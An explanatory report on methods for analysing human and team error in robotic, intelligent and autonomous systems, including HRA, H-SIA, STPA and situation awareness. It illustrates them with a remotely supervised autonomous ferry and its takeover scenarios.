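# How to analyse human and team error in robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems

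## What RIA systems are, and what counts as human error

Robotic, intelligent and autonomous (RIA) systems are machines and programs that do, with some independence, work that people used to do themselves or control step by step. People still monitor the machine, approve what it proposes and take control when it cannot handle a situation, and any of these tasks can go wrong. Human error analysis means trying to work out in advance which of a person's actions may fail, how often and under what conditions, or to reconstruct after an accident what people did and why. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of this work, dates most of its methods to between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. Their developers mostly designed them for control rooms and cockpits, not for the supervision of machines that choose their own actions.

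An autonomous passenger ferry, for example, crosses a harbour with nobody at the helm. Its software steers, keeps the timetable and avoids other boats. The operator, who sits in a control room ashore, is the person who supervises the system, approves its actions or takes over from it. On most crossings the operator only watches, but a few require a takeover, in which control passes from machine to operator. This happens either because the ferry requests it or because the operator sees a collision coming.

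### What the ISO report covers

The term RIA system comes from ISO/TR 9241-810, part 810 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020). Ergonomics is the discipline of fitting work, tools and surroundings to people. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, issued the document as a technical report, so it sets no requirements. CEN, the European standards committee, adopted the text unchanged as its own *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022).

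The report does not define its own subject. Existing standards define these technologies in conflicting ways, and the drafting committee did not think it could predict how people would use them, so it kept the everyday words "robotic", "intelligent" and "autonomous" and acknowledged that they overlap. The report covers physical machines such as robots and autonomous vehicles, systems embedded in a building or a street that people never consciously use, software agents that people work with through a screen, and software agents that act without being asked. It also covers the effects on people when several such systems interact, and the effects on society.

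The ferry is a physical RIA system, but RIA systems can also be software, such as a coding agent that rewrites part of a program and then waits for an engineer to approve the change. An engineer who approves a faulty change is in much the same position as an operator who doesn't correct a bad course, since both see the machine's work through a display and have limited time to judge it.

The committee sorted the human issues into six categories. Jonathan Earthy chaired the ISO subcommittee responsible for the report. In his slides, *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, he listed the matters that a safety requirement would have to settle for each category. The ferry examples in the table are illustrations.

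| Category | What a safety requirement has to settle, after Earthy | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of an RIA system on a human | Which effects on individuals to prevent | Hours of uneventful watching leave the operator drowsy |
| Interaction between human and RIA system | Situations to prevent, acceptable delay, authority to decide or override | Seconds between an alert and the last moment at which a turn still helps |
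| Several RIA systems interacting | Transparency, ability to override | The ferry and an autonomous workboat each wait for the other to pass |
| Organisational | Processes, governance, effects on stakeholders, learning behaviour | The company gives one operator three ferries |
| Social, cultural and ethical | Fairness, trust, offence, safeguarding, privacy | Cameras on deck film the passengers |
| Emergent societal | Loss of control, accountability | A city depends on ferries that few people can still steer by hand |

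Most of what an error analyst handles falls under interaction and organisation. Earthy lists "compromised safety through error, delay and violations" among the risks of neglecting ergonomics. Delay deserves separate mention because an operator who makes the right turn ten seconds too late can still hit the other boat.

Standards for interactive systems have so far treated the machine as a tool. The committee thinks this no longer fits agents that are probabilistic, connected and social, and that people form teams with. When two colleagues misunderstand each other, each has some idea how to notice it, how to interpret the other's odd behaviour and what to try instead. The committee asks what replaces those habits when one colleague is a machine. It concludes that ergonomics will have to work with new disciplines and "can require new tools, methods and approaches".

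That cautious conclusion rests on published literature (including futurology), reports of current products and discussion within the project team, not on trials of the older methods. The committee described its aim as "issues not answers" and left solutions to future standards. The report's list of abbreviations includes crew resource management (CRM), the aviation training in communication and shared workload, and Earthy and Downs mention CRM in a NATO paper on the draft. The list does not include HEART, a 1986 technique for estimating error probabilities. Being listed as an abbreviation is not a recommendation, so the case for adapting either method needs other evidence.

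CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from the US Naval Postgraduate School, takes a similar view of military systems. It states that no current method connects the properties a whole human-machine team must always preserve with software requirements that engineers can verify. On the ferry, such a property might be a minimum distance from every other boat, whoever is steering. The project description's writers have reason to stress this gap because they are proposing work to address it.

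### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason published the most familiar classification of unsafe acts in 1990. It turns on what the person intended.

In a slip, the operator intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the button for port when they mean to turn the ferry to starboard. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when the operator takes over and means to tell harbour control, but answers a telephone call and forgets. In a mistake, the operator carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, the operator leaves the ferry on its course after wrongly judging that a sailing boat will pass astern.

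A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. For example, the operator mutes the proximity alarm because it sounds on every crossing, even though company rules forbid muting it. If everyone on the shift does this and the supervisor tolerates it, the violation is routine. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* calls a violation exceptional only if it is unusual and leaders do not condone it. Reason's scheme also includes sabotage, but people who commit violations usually intend no harm.

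The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Slips and lapses happen in familiar work that needs little conscious attention. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, drawing on the UK Health and Safety Executive's scheme, notes that experienced and well-trained people make them too. A refresher course will therefore do little for an operator who pressed the wrong button, but moving the buttons apart might help a lot. A mistake calls for better information or better training in judging situations, and a routine violation is usually a sign that a rule or an alarm does not suit the work.

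An analyst cannot see the operator's intentions. "The operator did not take over" fits all four types, because the operator may have clicked on the wrong ferry, forgotten a warning from a minute earlier, judged the gap wide enough, or left the desk against the rules. The control room log would look much the same in each case. To tell which type occurred, the analyst needs the operator's account or a recording of the screens, and sometimes neither is enough.

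### Skill, rule and knowledge

Reason built his scheme on an earlier one by Jens Rasmussen, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts. Rasmussen, an engineer at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, had helped design a reactor control room and watched technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he divided skilled work into three levels according to how a person controls it.

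Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control. An operator who has taken over and is easing the ferry alongside the pier with a joystick does not think about each hand movement. The moving picture of the pier provides what Rasmussen called signals, which are continuous data about position and time that need no interpretation.

At the rule-based level, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure. For example, when a motorboat approaches from the ferry's starboard side, the operator recognises a crossing and applies the rule to give way. The shape on the radar now works as a sign, which triggers a known response. The operator can usually state the rule afterwards, but people can seldom do this for a skill.

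Operators rely on knowledge-based behaviour when no rule fits the situation. Suppose the ferry stops in mid-channel with no alarm, its camera and radar give conflicting readings of what lies ahead, and no procedure covers this. The operator has to set a goal, form some idea of what the software is doing, think of possible actions and test them mentally before trying one. To do this, the operator has to treat the readings on the screen as symbols, which are parts of a mental model they can reason with.

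Moving up to this level is hard, as Rasmussen illustrated with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents that the designers had anticipated, and they had not anticipated this one. Another described how the crew were still trying to decide which procedure to follow, when nobody had written the one they needed. The ferry operator has the same difficulty when paging through the checklists for engine failure and sensor failure while the ferry does something that neither covers.

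Reason's combined scheme places slips and lapses at the skill level and divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based. A rule-based mistake is the use of a good rule in the wrong situation or the use of a bad rule. For example, an operator applies a good rule wrongly when they treat an overtaking boat as a crossing one, and follows a bad rule when they have learned to dismiss any alarm in the rain as spray on the sensor. A knowledge-based mistake comes from an incomplete or false understanding of the system, or from biased reasoning.

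The ferry's software does the routine steering and applies the ordinary rules of the road, so a larger share of the situations that reach the operator are unfamiliar. Rasmussen anticipated this, writing that highly automated plants need people mainly to keep conditions right and to deal with "badly structured and probably unforeseen" events. The supervisor of an RIA system therefore has to do the hardest kind of thinking under time pressure, in the ferry's case with another boat approaching and perhaps half a minute to act.

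### Putting a number on error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the family of methods that identify human errors in a task, estimate their probability and look for ways to reduce it. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP):

HEP = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities for error

Suppose operators in a simulator meet 600 situations that call for a takeover and miss three. The HEP is 3/600, or 0.005. If the real ferry needs 40 takeovers a year, operators would miss 0.2 a year, or one every five years. But three misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.015, so the true rate could be anywhere from one miss in 25 years to one in less than two.

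A human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and the opportunities can be as hard to count as the errors. Takeover requests are easy to count, but watching is continuous, so nobody can say how many chances the operator had during a crossing to notice a drifting log. The analyst has to choose one unit, such as a crossing or a hazard, and use it throughout, because an HEP per crossing and an HEP per hazard are different quantities.

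A performance shaping factor is any condition that makes an error more or less likely. For the ferry operator, these include available time, training, fatigue, screen layout and the number of ferries to watch. Many HRA methods, including HEART, start with a baseline error probability for a type of task and adjust it for the factors present.

The usual steps of an HRA run in this order:

1. Define the problem. For the ferry: how likely is it that a necessary takeover comes too late?
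2. Analyse the task, breaking the operator's job into steps.
3. Identify the errors that could occur at each step.
4. Represent them, together with machine failures, in a diagram such as a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Here the analyst also looks for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely.
5. Screen out errors that could hardly matter.
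6. Quantify the rest by giving each an HEP.
7. Assess the impact by combining the HEPs with equipment failure rates into a risk of collision.
8. Look for ways to reduce the errors that contribute most.
9. Check the quality of the analysis, preferably with someone who did not carry it out.
10. Document the assumptions, data and judgements, so that others can repeat or dispute the result.

The sixth step, quantification, is the weakest. Rasmussen complained in 1983 that reliability engineers, pressed for predictions, had tried to quantify human performance prematurely. Nearly forty years later, Read and colleagues still report doubts about the error estimates and about the methods' overall reliability and validity. They cite Embrey and Stanton, who both developed such methods, as saying that analysts should concentrate on finding possible errors rather than quantifying them. An analyst who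 goes straight from the third step to the eighth has often done the most useful part of the work.

### The objection to "human error"

Some specialists would rather drop the term "human error" altogether. Their argument goes back to the Second World War, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why B-17 bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they landed. The switches for the gear and the flaps were identical and sat side by side. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the gear switch and a wedge to the flap switch, and this kind of "pilot error" virtually disappeared without any change in the pilots.

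Read and colleagues quote the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who says that human error is "not an explanation of failure, it demands an explanation". If the ferry hits a kayak, investigators might find that the operator had looked away for forty seconds. If they then write "operator error" and order retraining, they stop before asking why one person was watching three ferries, how many false alarms there had been on that shift, and who put the takeover button inside a menu. These questions matter because any other operator at that desk may well look away too.

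Read and colleagues add that people use "human error" to mean the cause of an accident, the faulty act itself or the harm that followed. The phrase draws attention to the last person at the controls, whose conduct investigators can compare with written procedures, and away from managers and designers, whose decisions look like reasonable trade-offs. Hindsight makes the right action seem obvious. An accident can also happen without any error, when ordinary adjustments by many people together carry a system past its safe limits.

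The statistics are loose in the same way. Claims that human failure causes between 50 and 90% of accidents are common across industries. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* attributes 41 of 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 to human failure, about three quarters. Such a count depends on where the investigators stopped looking for causes. People also often use it to argue for replacing people with automation, which on the ferry makes the helmsman a supervisor and gives the analyst a new set of errors to look for.

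Within the profession, Read and colleagues see three groups. Some specialists keep the term "human error" because they want to learn from errors. Others use it with outsiders but look for organisational causes in their own work. Read and colleagues expect a growing number to abandon the term as unclear and harmful.

Designers can fairly reply that they have to choose between two takeover screens before the ferry carries its first passenger. To choose well, they need to know which of the operator's actions may fail on each screen, and roughly how often. Knowing that accidents emerge from whole systems does not tell them which screen is better. Read and colleagues concede much of this, and recommend that specialists keep using predictive methods to support design while considering the wider system. Lynch's doctoral thesis on uncrewed ships takes a similar approach, with a chapter on predicting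 "design induced errors" in a remote control centre. Given the doubts about the numbers, the designers' case is stronger for predicting which actions may fail than for predicting how often they will.

The objection is therefore right about explaining accidents but much weaker against predicting errors. In the rest of this report, "human error" means an action or omission, including a late action, that departs from what the person intended or from what the task required at that moment. The analyst defines what the task requires before counting errors and, after an accident, judges the operator by what the operator could have known at the time. The term does not imply blame, and identifying an error never completes an explanation. Violations are a separate category because the person chose to commit them.

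## Mapping the work that people and machines share

An analyst can only tell whether an operator's action departed from what the task required if there is a description of the task to compare it with. The usual description for human work is a hierarchical task analysis (HTA). The analyst writes down an overall goal, divides it into sub-goals and divides those again. Each level also gets a plan, which gives the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them. For the helmsman of an ordinary ferry, part of an HTA might look like this:

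- 0 Cross the harbour
  - 1 Leave the pier
  - 2 Keep clear of other boats
    - 2.1 Look for boats
    - 2.2 Judge whether any of them is on a collision course
    - 2.3 Decide who gives way
    - 2.4 Change course or speed
  - 3 Berth at the far side

The plan for step 2 would be to repeat 2.1 and 2.2 throughout the crossing, and to do 2.3 and 2.4 whenever a boat is on a collision course. The analyst then asks how each of the lowest-level steps could go wrong.

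In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from such an analysis of a traditional ship's crew, then used expert opinion to identify which errors might occur if the same ship were controlled remotely. This is a reasonable way to begin while there are so few remote ships to observe. But a task list based on a crewed bridge can easily omit checking whether the software has noticed a boat. Using their own risk model, they identified poorly coordinated interaction between people and computers during decision-making as the pivotal problem, and a traditional crew's task list includes little about that interaction.

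### Why a fixed list of human tasks fails

An ordinary autopilot is a tool that executes commands, and everyone knows beforehand which jobs it does. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) calls this way of sharing work static. On an autonomous ship the sharing is dynamic, because the same job passes between the software and the operator during a voyage. The ferry's software may keep clear of other boats for most of a crossing, with the operator taking over for one minute in the middle.

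Steps 2.3 and 2.4 in the helmsman's list therefore become human tasks only after a takeover. Before a takeover, the operator has to judge whether the software will do these steps properly, a task missing from the list. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, point out that software updates to driverless cars may change how the cars and their remote operators divide the work. A task list that was correct may therefore be wrong after an update.

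Control can pass from the machine to the operator in two ways. In a requested takeover, the machine detects that it cannot handle the situation and alerts the operator. In an unrequested takeover, the operator gets no alert and has to notice the hazard, realise that the machine is not dealing with it, and step in. This often happens because of a silent failure, which is a failure that the machine neither detects nor reports. An alert lost on a broken radio link leaves the operator in the same position, even though the software sent it.

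Cheng and colleagues observe that both situations can end in the same error, a failure to take over, but through different mechanisms. An analyst who uses a single entry, "operator fails to take over", for both merges two tasks that need different remedies. A louder alarm may help with the requested takeover but does nothing for the other.

### H-SIA: events first, then tasks

Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) is a method for analysing the people and the machine together. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) presented it for ship collisions. The method has two parts, an event sequence diagram and a concurrent task analysis.

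The event sequence diagram starts from an initiating event and branches as things go well or badly. To build it, the analyst works through a flowchart of questions about the system's design and its degree of autonomy, and the answers determine which events to add. Cheng and colleagues drew one for milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. They assumed that the software could avoid one boat by itself but not two. In outline, the sequence runs as follows:

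1. One or more boats appear on a collision course with the ferry.
2. If there is only one, the software detects and avoids it.
3. If there are two, the operator has to detect them, with or without an alarm.
4. The operator takes over.
5. The operator steers clear of both.

The last two events can each turn out adequate, inadequate or failed, and the diagram ends in safety, a near miss or a collision. Cheng and colleagues use "near miss" in an unusual sense, to mean that the ferry has avoided the collision but still has a control or manoeuvring problem that makes the next crossing more dangerous.

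Their two-boat scenario is a good test of any mapping method. The ferry detects the first boat at 40 metres and stops to let it pass, which leaves the ferry in the path of the second boat. The software has handled the first boat as its designers intended, but the ferry will collide with the second unless the operator intervenes.

In the concurrent task analysis, the analyst then names the agents (here the operator and the software), gives them a common top task such as avoiding collision, and rewrites these events as high-level tasks for each agent. Some tasks, such as watching the screens, must continue all the time alongside the others, and the analyst marks these as parallel tasks. The analyst then divides the high-level tasks into subtasks.

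Subdivision needs a rule for stopping, since "press the button" could become "move the hand" and "extend a finger" if the analyst had the patience. H-SIA takes its rule from the information-decision-action model, which researchers first developed to describe how nuclear plant operators respond to an accident. Information covers collecting and sorting data, decision covers assessing the situation and choosing what to do, and action covers doing it. According to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control*, the analyst may stop when three conditions hold:

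- The task belongs to only one of the three phases.
- Any exchange with another agent is explicit. A task that needs another agent's output, or supplies input to another agent, is an interface task.
- Any dependence on an earlier result is explicit. A task whose outcome decides whether a later task happens at all is a trigger task.

"Take over and avoid the second boat" fails the first condition because it combines noticing, deciding and steering. "Press the takeover button" meets the condition because it is only an action. It is also an interface task, because the software has to change mode when it receives the command. The analyst must therefore write a matching task for the software.

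The operator of milliAmpere2 had seven basic tasks: monitor the screens, detect possible dangers, hear or see the alarm, press the takeover button, assess the collision risk, choose a strategy, and steer with the joystick. Cheng and colleagues turned each task into an error by negating it, so pressing the takeover button became "does not press the button for takeover control timely".

H-SIA is appealing largely because it describes software in the same three phases as people. If the camera misses a boat, the software has an information failure, so it makes no decision and the operator hears no alert. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human* (2020) added fault trees to the method so that analysts can trace a failure like this from one agent to another. The results can also guide measurement, as when Cheng and colleagues used their seven tasks to decide what to record in a ferry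 simulator.

*Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications* (Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 2024) models a truck approaching the limits of the roads and weather in which its software can drive. The software should detect the limit and alert the driver. If it doesn't, the driver may still notice. If the driver doesn't notice either, the truck should bring itself to a safe stop. Once the truck is past the limit, a control centre can also warn the driver, but only if it has received a notification. Drawing this sequence as an event diagram makes it obvious that two of these safeguards may depend on the same software detecting the same limit.

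Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues describe the task analysis as success-oriented, meaning it sets out what each agent must do for things to go well. This makes it systematic within a scenario, but it yields no tasks, and therefore no errors, for scenarios the analysts haven't drawn. H-SIA would not have produced the two-boat case if the analysts had considered only one boat at a time.

### Twenty-two errors or a hundred and ninety

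*Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019) combined HTA with a cognitive model and identified 22 human errors, whereas an earlier study of autonomous ships by Cheng and colleagues identified 190.

Much of the gap comes from how specific the entries are. The shorter list has general failures, such as misreading information, giving a command too late or sending it to the wrong ship. The longer list ties each failure to a particular object, with separate entries for not perceiving information about other ships and about the ship's technical condition. One entry in the shorter list can therefore become many in the longer one. The 190 entries also include errors in changing the operating mode and in judging whether the conditions suit the software, so the two studies probably didn't cover quite the same work.

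Neither total measures danger, so 190 listed errors do not make a ship almost nine times as risky as one with 22. But the level of detail matters a great deal once an analyst assigns probabilities to the errors. Suppose a takeover has seven steps, each with a human error probability of 0.003, and any error makes the takeover fail. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.997⁷, or about 2.1%. If another analyst splits each step into four and gives every new step the same 0.003, the calculated chance of failure rises to 1 − 0.997²⁸, or about 8.1%, even though the ferry has not changed.

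The right level of detail depends on the purpose. A designer laying out a screen needs to know which item of information the operator might miss, and can use something like the longer list. An analyst who wants an overall probability should divide tasks only as far as the available error data do.

### STPA: accidents as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from losses. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases the method on the assumption that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. For example, such an accident could happen when a ferry stops correctly for one boat but ends up in the path of another.

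The method has four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a passenger's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the ferry coming too close to another boat. In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. On the ferry, the company sets rules for the operator, the operator commands the software, and the software commands the thrusters. Feedback runs the other way, from sensors to software and from software to the operator's screen.

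In the third step the analyst takes every control action in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, here applied to the ferry:

- **Not providing the action causes a hazard.** The operator does not take over when a second boat is approaching.
- **Providing it causes a hazard.** The operator takes over while the software is in the middle of a correct avoidance manoeuvre.
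- **Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order causes a hazard.** The operator takes over when there is no longer room to turn.
- **Stopping it too soon or applying it too long causes a hazard.** The operator reverses away from one boat and keeps going into the path of another.

Each sentence needs to include the context, because taking over is unsafe only in some contexts. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes making a separate table of contexts for each control action. For the takeover command, each row would be one combination of the number of boats, the ferry's mode and whether there is an alert.

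The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The central idea is the process model, which *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2024) describes as what a controller uses to determine its control actions. This model is stored data in software and an understanding of the situation in a person, and either can be wrong. In a silent failure on the ferry, both are wrong, because the software has registered only one boat and the operator thinks it has registered both.

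*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which software proposes plans for several drones and an operator approves them. If the software revises its plan too often, the operator is constantly reviewing, and approves a plan after it has stopped fitting the mission. A list of operator errors would include the late approval but would not lead anyone to look at how often the software sends revisions.

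STPA needs no failure data and can begin when the system is only a sketch. Leveson, who originated the method, says that it finds problems early in development that teams previously discovered only in operation. She is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible because a control diagram requires much less detail than a task analysis. However, STPA does not produce probabilities, and the number of contexts to analyse grows quickly.

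STPA is also easy to do badly. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface*, applied it to a remotely operated ship, with four losses and twelve hazards. They treated the interface between operator and ship as a controller, which usefully showed that it might pass on an outdated command. But many of the unsafe actions they list already include a cause, such as the operator failing to send a command "due to a lack of timely information from the interface". Fatigue or a wrong belief about the ship could cause the same omission, and an analyst who fixes the cause in the third step may never look for these in the fourth. Hasbullah and Theotokatos acknowledge that they worked from secondary data, which may limit how well their results fit real operations.

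### When several controllers share one process

Standard STPA examines one controller's action at a time. Kopeikin and colleagues think this gives too little guidance for analysing teams, and describe nine things that happen when controllers collaborate. Controllers may coordinate laterally, close control loops for each other, align their understanding, share authority or transfer it. Authority, hierarchy, membership and connections can also each change while the system is running. They classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found more complex collaboration of this kind in systems not yet in service than in systems already flying, though they caution that their sample is not representative.

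Their extension looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. Take a single action on the ferry, moving out of the second boat's path, and two controllers who could perform it. There are four combinations:

- Neither acts, and the boats collide.
- Only the software acts, which is fine if it can cope with two boats.
- Only the operator acts, as in a proper takeover.
- Both act, and the software brakes while the operator tries to accelerate clear.

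The order of the handover also matters. The ferry drifts uncontrolled if the software stops steering before the operator starts, but if the operator starts first, both briefly steer at once.

For n controllers with m possible actions each, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations. Two controllers with two actions each give 16, and three with three actions each give 512, before considering order. Kopeikin's thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), therefore includes an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. The method looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the method's inventor carried out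 the analysis, and a second analysis of almost any system will find something new.

### The ferry, mapped both ways

Suppose the ferry is halfway across the harbour. A motorboat approaches, and the software stops the ferry to let it pass. A second boat then heads for the stationary ferry. On one branch, the software detects that handling two boats exceeds its limits and sends a takeover request. On the other, it has detected only the first boat, and the operator's screen shows "giving way" and no alert.

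| Operator's task | Software requests a takeover | Software fails silently | Unsafe control action in STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Misses the alert, or thinks it concerns another ferry | Reads "giving way" and does not look for a second boat | Takeover not provided |
| Take over | Spends too long checking whether the alert is genuine | Sees the boat but waits for the software to react | Takeover provided too late |
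| Assess and plan | Considers only the boat that the alert mentions | Thinks the boat will turn, because the software seems unconcerned | Wrong manoeuvre provided |
| Steer | Reverses from one boat into the path of the other | Does the same, probably with less time to correct it | Reverse thrust applied too long |
| Hand control back | Returns to automatic once the motorboat has gone | Returns control to software that still has not registered the second boat | Manual control stopped too soon |

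The two middle columns of this table come from H-SIA, because its event diagram splits at the alarm and the analyst has to follow both branches. The STPA column has one entry for both branches, and the analyst would distinguish them only later, when asking how the unsafe action could come about.

STPA supplies the last row, an error in handing control back. The seven basic tasks for milliAmpere2 end at the joystick, so an analyst would not find this error by negating them, but would find it by asking whether manual control could stop too soon. An analyst with time for both methods might draw the control structure first to decide which scenarios matter, then use H-SIA on the few that involve a takeover. Truck researchers have already combined the two. Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues took their event diagrams and task analyses from a larger procedure that also includes STPA and fault trees.

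### Normal, degraded and emergency states

A crossing can go wrong for reasons unrelated to other boats, and the division of work changes each time. Thieme and colleagues mapped this work for a planned ferry for up to 25 passengers in the Norwegian city of Florø. The ferry normally has no crew aboard, but two people ashore support it. One stays in the supervision centre, while the other, the safety supervisor, can reach the ferry in a fast boat within minutes. The designers defined four fallback conditions meant to keep passengers safe, which the table sorts by severity.

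| State | What the ferry does | What may bring it about | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crosses and docks automatically | No fault, suitable weather | Monitor, answer calls |
| Degraded | Stays at the quay | Bad weather, low battery, control fault | Decide when service can resume |
| Degraded | Heads for the nearest quay | Propulsion fault, partial power loss, sick passenger | Choose this option, prepare to help ashore |
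| Emergency | Stops and holds its position | Navigation software fault, ferry outside its permitted area | Reach the ferry, then steer or tow it in |
| Emergency | Drops an anchor | Total power loss, or the safety supervisor's decision | Reach the ferry and tow it in |

The map should cover the transitions at least as carefully as the states. For each transition, it should show what triggers it, who or what decides, what information they need, and how the ferry gets back to normal. The anchor drops automatically when power fails, so the operator's task is to find out that it has dropped. The decision to head for the nearest quay is mainly the safety supervisor's, so someone must first notice that a passenger is ill.

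No fallback is safe in every situation. Holding position makes sense when the navigation software has failed in open water, but it is the worst thing to do when a boat is bearing down on the ferry. Thieme and colleagues accept that the ferry may be unable to carry out any of the four fallbacks if it is on fire or sinking.

In an emergency, control also passes from the software or the desk ashore to the safety supervisor, who boards the ferry with a portable joystick. In VALU3S's *Human interaction safety analysis (HISA)*, a method so far used mostly for cars, analysts write out the exchange between human and machine during such a handover and look for failures in it. For the ferry, the exchange might consist of a request, an acknowledgement, a button press and a confirmation that manual mode is active. If the confirmation is missing, the supervisor may push the joystick while the ferry is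 still steering itself.

### Signs of a poor map

The most serious fault is a task assigned to no one. Removing a ferry's crew also removes everything they did, including things no one thought of as tasks. Thieme and colleagues looked for these by comparing their design with Norwegian regulations, paragraph by paragraph, and asking who would now meet each requirement. They assigned keeping watch to the software and first aid to the safety supervisor. The supervisor is also responsible for rescue, because the ferry carries neither life rafts nor a rescue boat. They say further analysis is needed to show that this is as safe as having a crew. A supervisor who is several minutes away by boat may arrive too late to help a passenger who has stopped breathing.

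Assigning a task to two owners can be as bad as assigning it to none. In the emergency procedure for the Florø ferry, the safety supervisor and the supervision centre both respond to the alarm and assess the ferry's condition. This duplication may be deliberate and useful, but the map should then show who speaks first and whose assessment counts, because otherwise each may wait for the other. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* reports this kind of confusion, with unclear roles and degraded communication, in a Norwegian programme that certifies people to fly several drones at once.

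Tasks with no prompt are another bad sign. In *Trigger Analysis*, Dix, Ramduny-Ellis and Wilkinson ask what makes each step happen when it does, and whether it would survive an interruption, a delay or shared responsibility. Unlike "Respond to alarm", which has an obvious prompt, "Monitor the ferry" relies on the operator remembering to look, and a telephone call can displace the task without anyone noticing. A better entry would give an interval or an event, such as checking for other boats every time the ferry stops.

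Some faults in the diagram are visible from its shape. For example, an alert may leave the software without reaching a human task, or an arrow may lead into manual control with none leading out. The diagram may also show every takeover beginning with a request, or place all the possible errors on the human side. In each case the analyst has probably drawn the system as its designers expect it to work, and should ask an operator what happens when something goes wrong.

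## Errors from watching: lost situation awareness, boredom and late takeover

"Monitor the ferry" is a single line on a task map, but it takes up most of the operator's shift. After hours of watching, even an operator who has looked at the screen throughout finds it harder to notice a second boat heading for the stationary ferry, realise that the software has missed it and steer clear in time.

### Three levels of situation awareness

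Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined situation awareness at three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) gives the example of a collision at sea, where a person may fail to detect the other vessel, misjudge whether the courses cross, or wrongly predict whether the vessels will meet.

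On the ferry, an operator makes an error of perception if they never see the second boat because the camera view is on another monitor. They make an error of comprehension if they see the boat but assume "giving way" on the display refers to it, when the software is giving way to a different boat. They make an error of projection if they know the software has missed the boat but expect the boat to pass ten metres astern, without allowing for the current that is pushing the ferry backwards.

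Most of the errors may occur at the first level, perception. Ramos and colleagues cite an aviation study in which 76% of pilots' situation awareness errors came from not perceiving information they needed. In some of those cases the pilot had not been given the information, or the system had presented it unclearly, so the figure partly reflects bad displays. An operator ashore depends even more on the display because they cannot feel the ferry roll or look out of a window.

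An analyst can tell the levels of situation awareness apart in a simulator by freezing the scenario, blanking the screens and asking the operator how many boats are within 200 metres, which of them the software is avoiding, and where the motorboat will be in thirty seconds. The analyst can't pause a real crossing to ask these questions. An eye tracker can show that the operator never looked at a boat, but a glance at it doesn't prove that they understood what it was doing.

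Ramos and colleagues note that most human reliability analysis methods rate the conditions that affect situation awareness, such as training, fatigue and interface quality, rather than treating situation awareness itself as a performance shaping factor. An analyst who lowers the ferry's rating for a cluttered screen and again for the poor awareness that the clutter causes counts the same problem twice.

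Good awareness does not guarantee good performance either, because an operator can understand the situation perfectly and still have too little room to turn. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

### Out of the loop

People who control something themselves get constant feedback. A ferry helmsman who turns the wheel expects the bow to swing, sees whether it does, and corrects their idea of the wind and current if it doesn't. When software steers, the operator sees the same swing without having predicted it, so a surprising movement is easy to overlook. After an hour, the operator may still know roughly where the ferry is but have lost track of why it is on that course. Operators are "out of the loop" when they no longer follow what the machine is doing well enough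 to step in at once.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the idea with a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions from stored rules, and the experimenters varied how much control the participants kept. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do next. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Workload ratings did not change with the amount of automation, so lighter work alone doesn't explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible". They were right to be cautious, because they measured awareness and decision times and could only infer the kind of processing.

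In later slides, Endsley split recovery into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. An alarm helps mainly with detection. The ferry operator who hears one still has to find out which boats are near, what the software was trying to do and how fast the ferry is moving.

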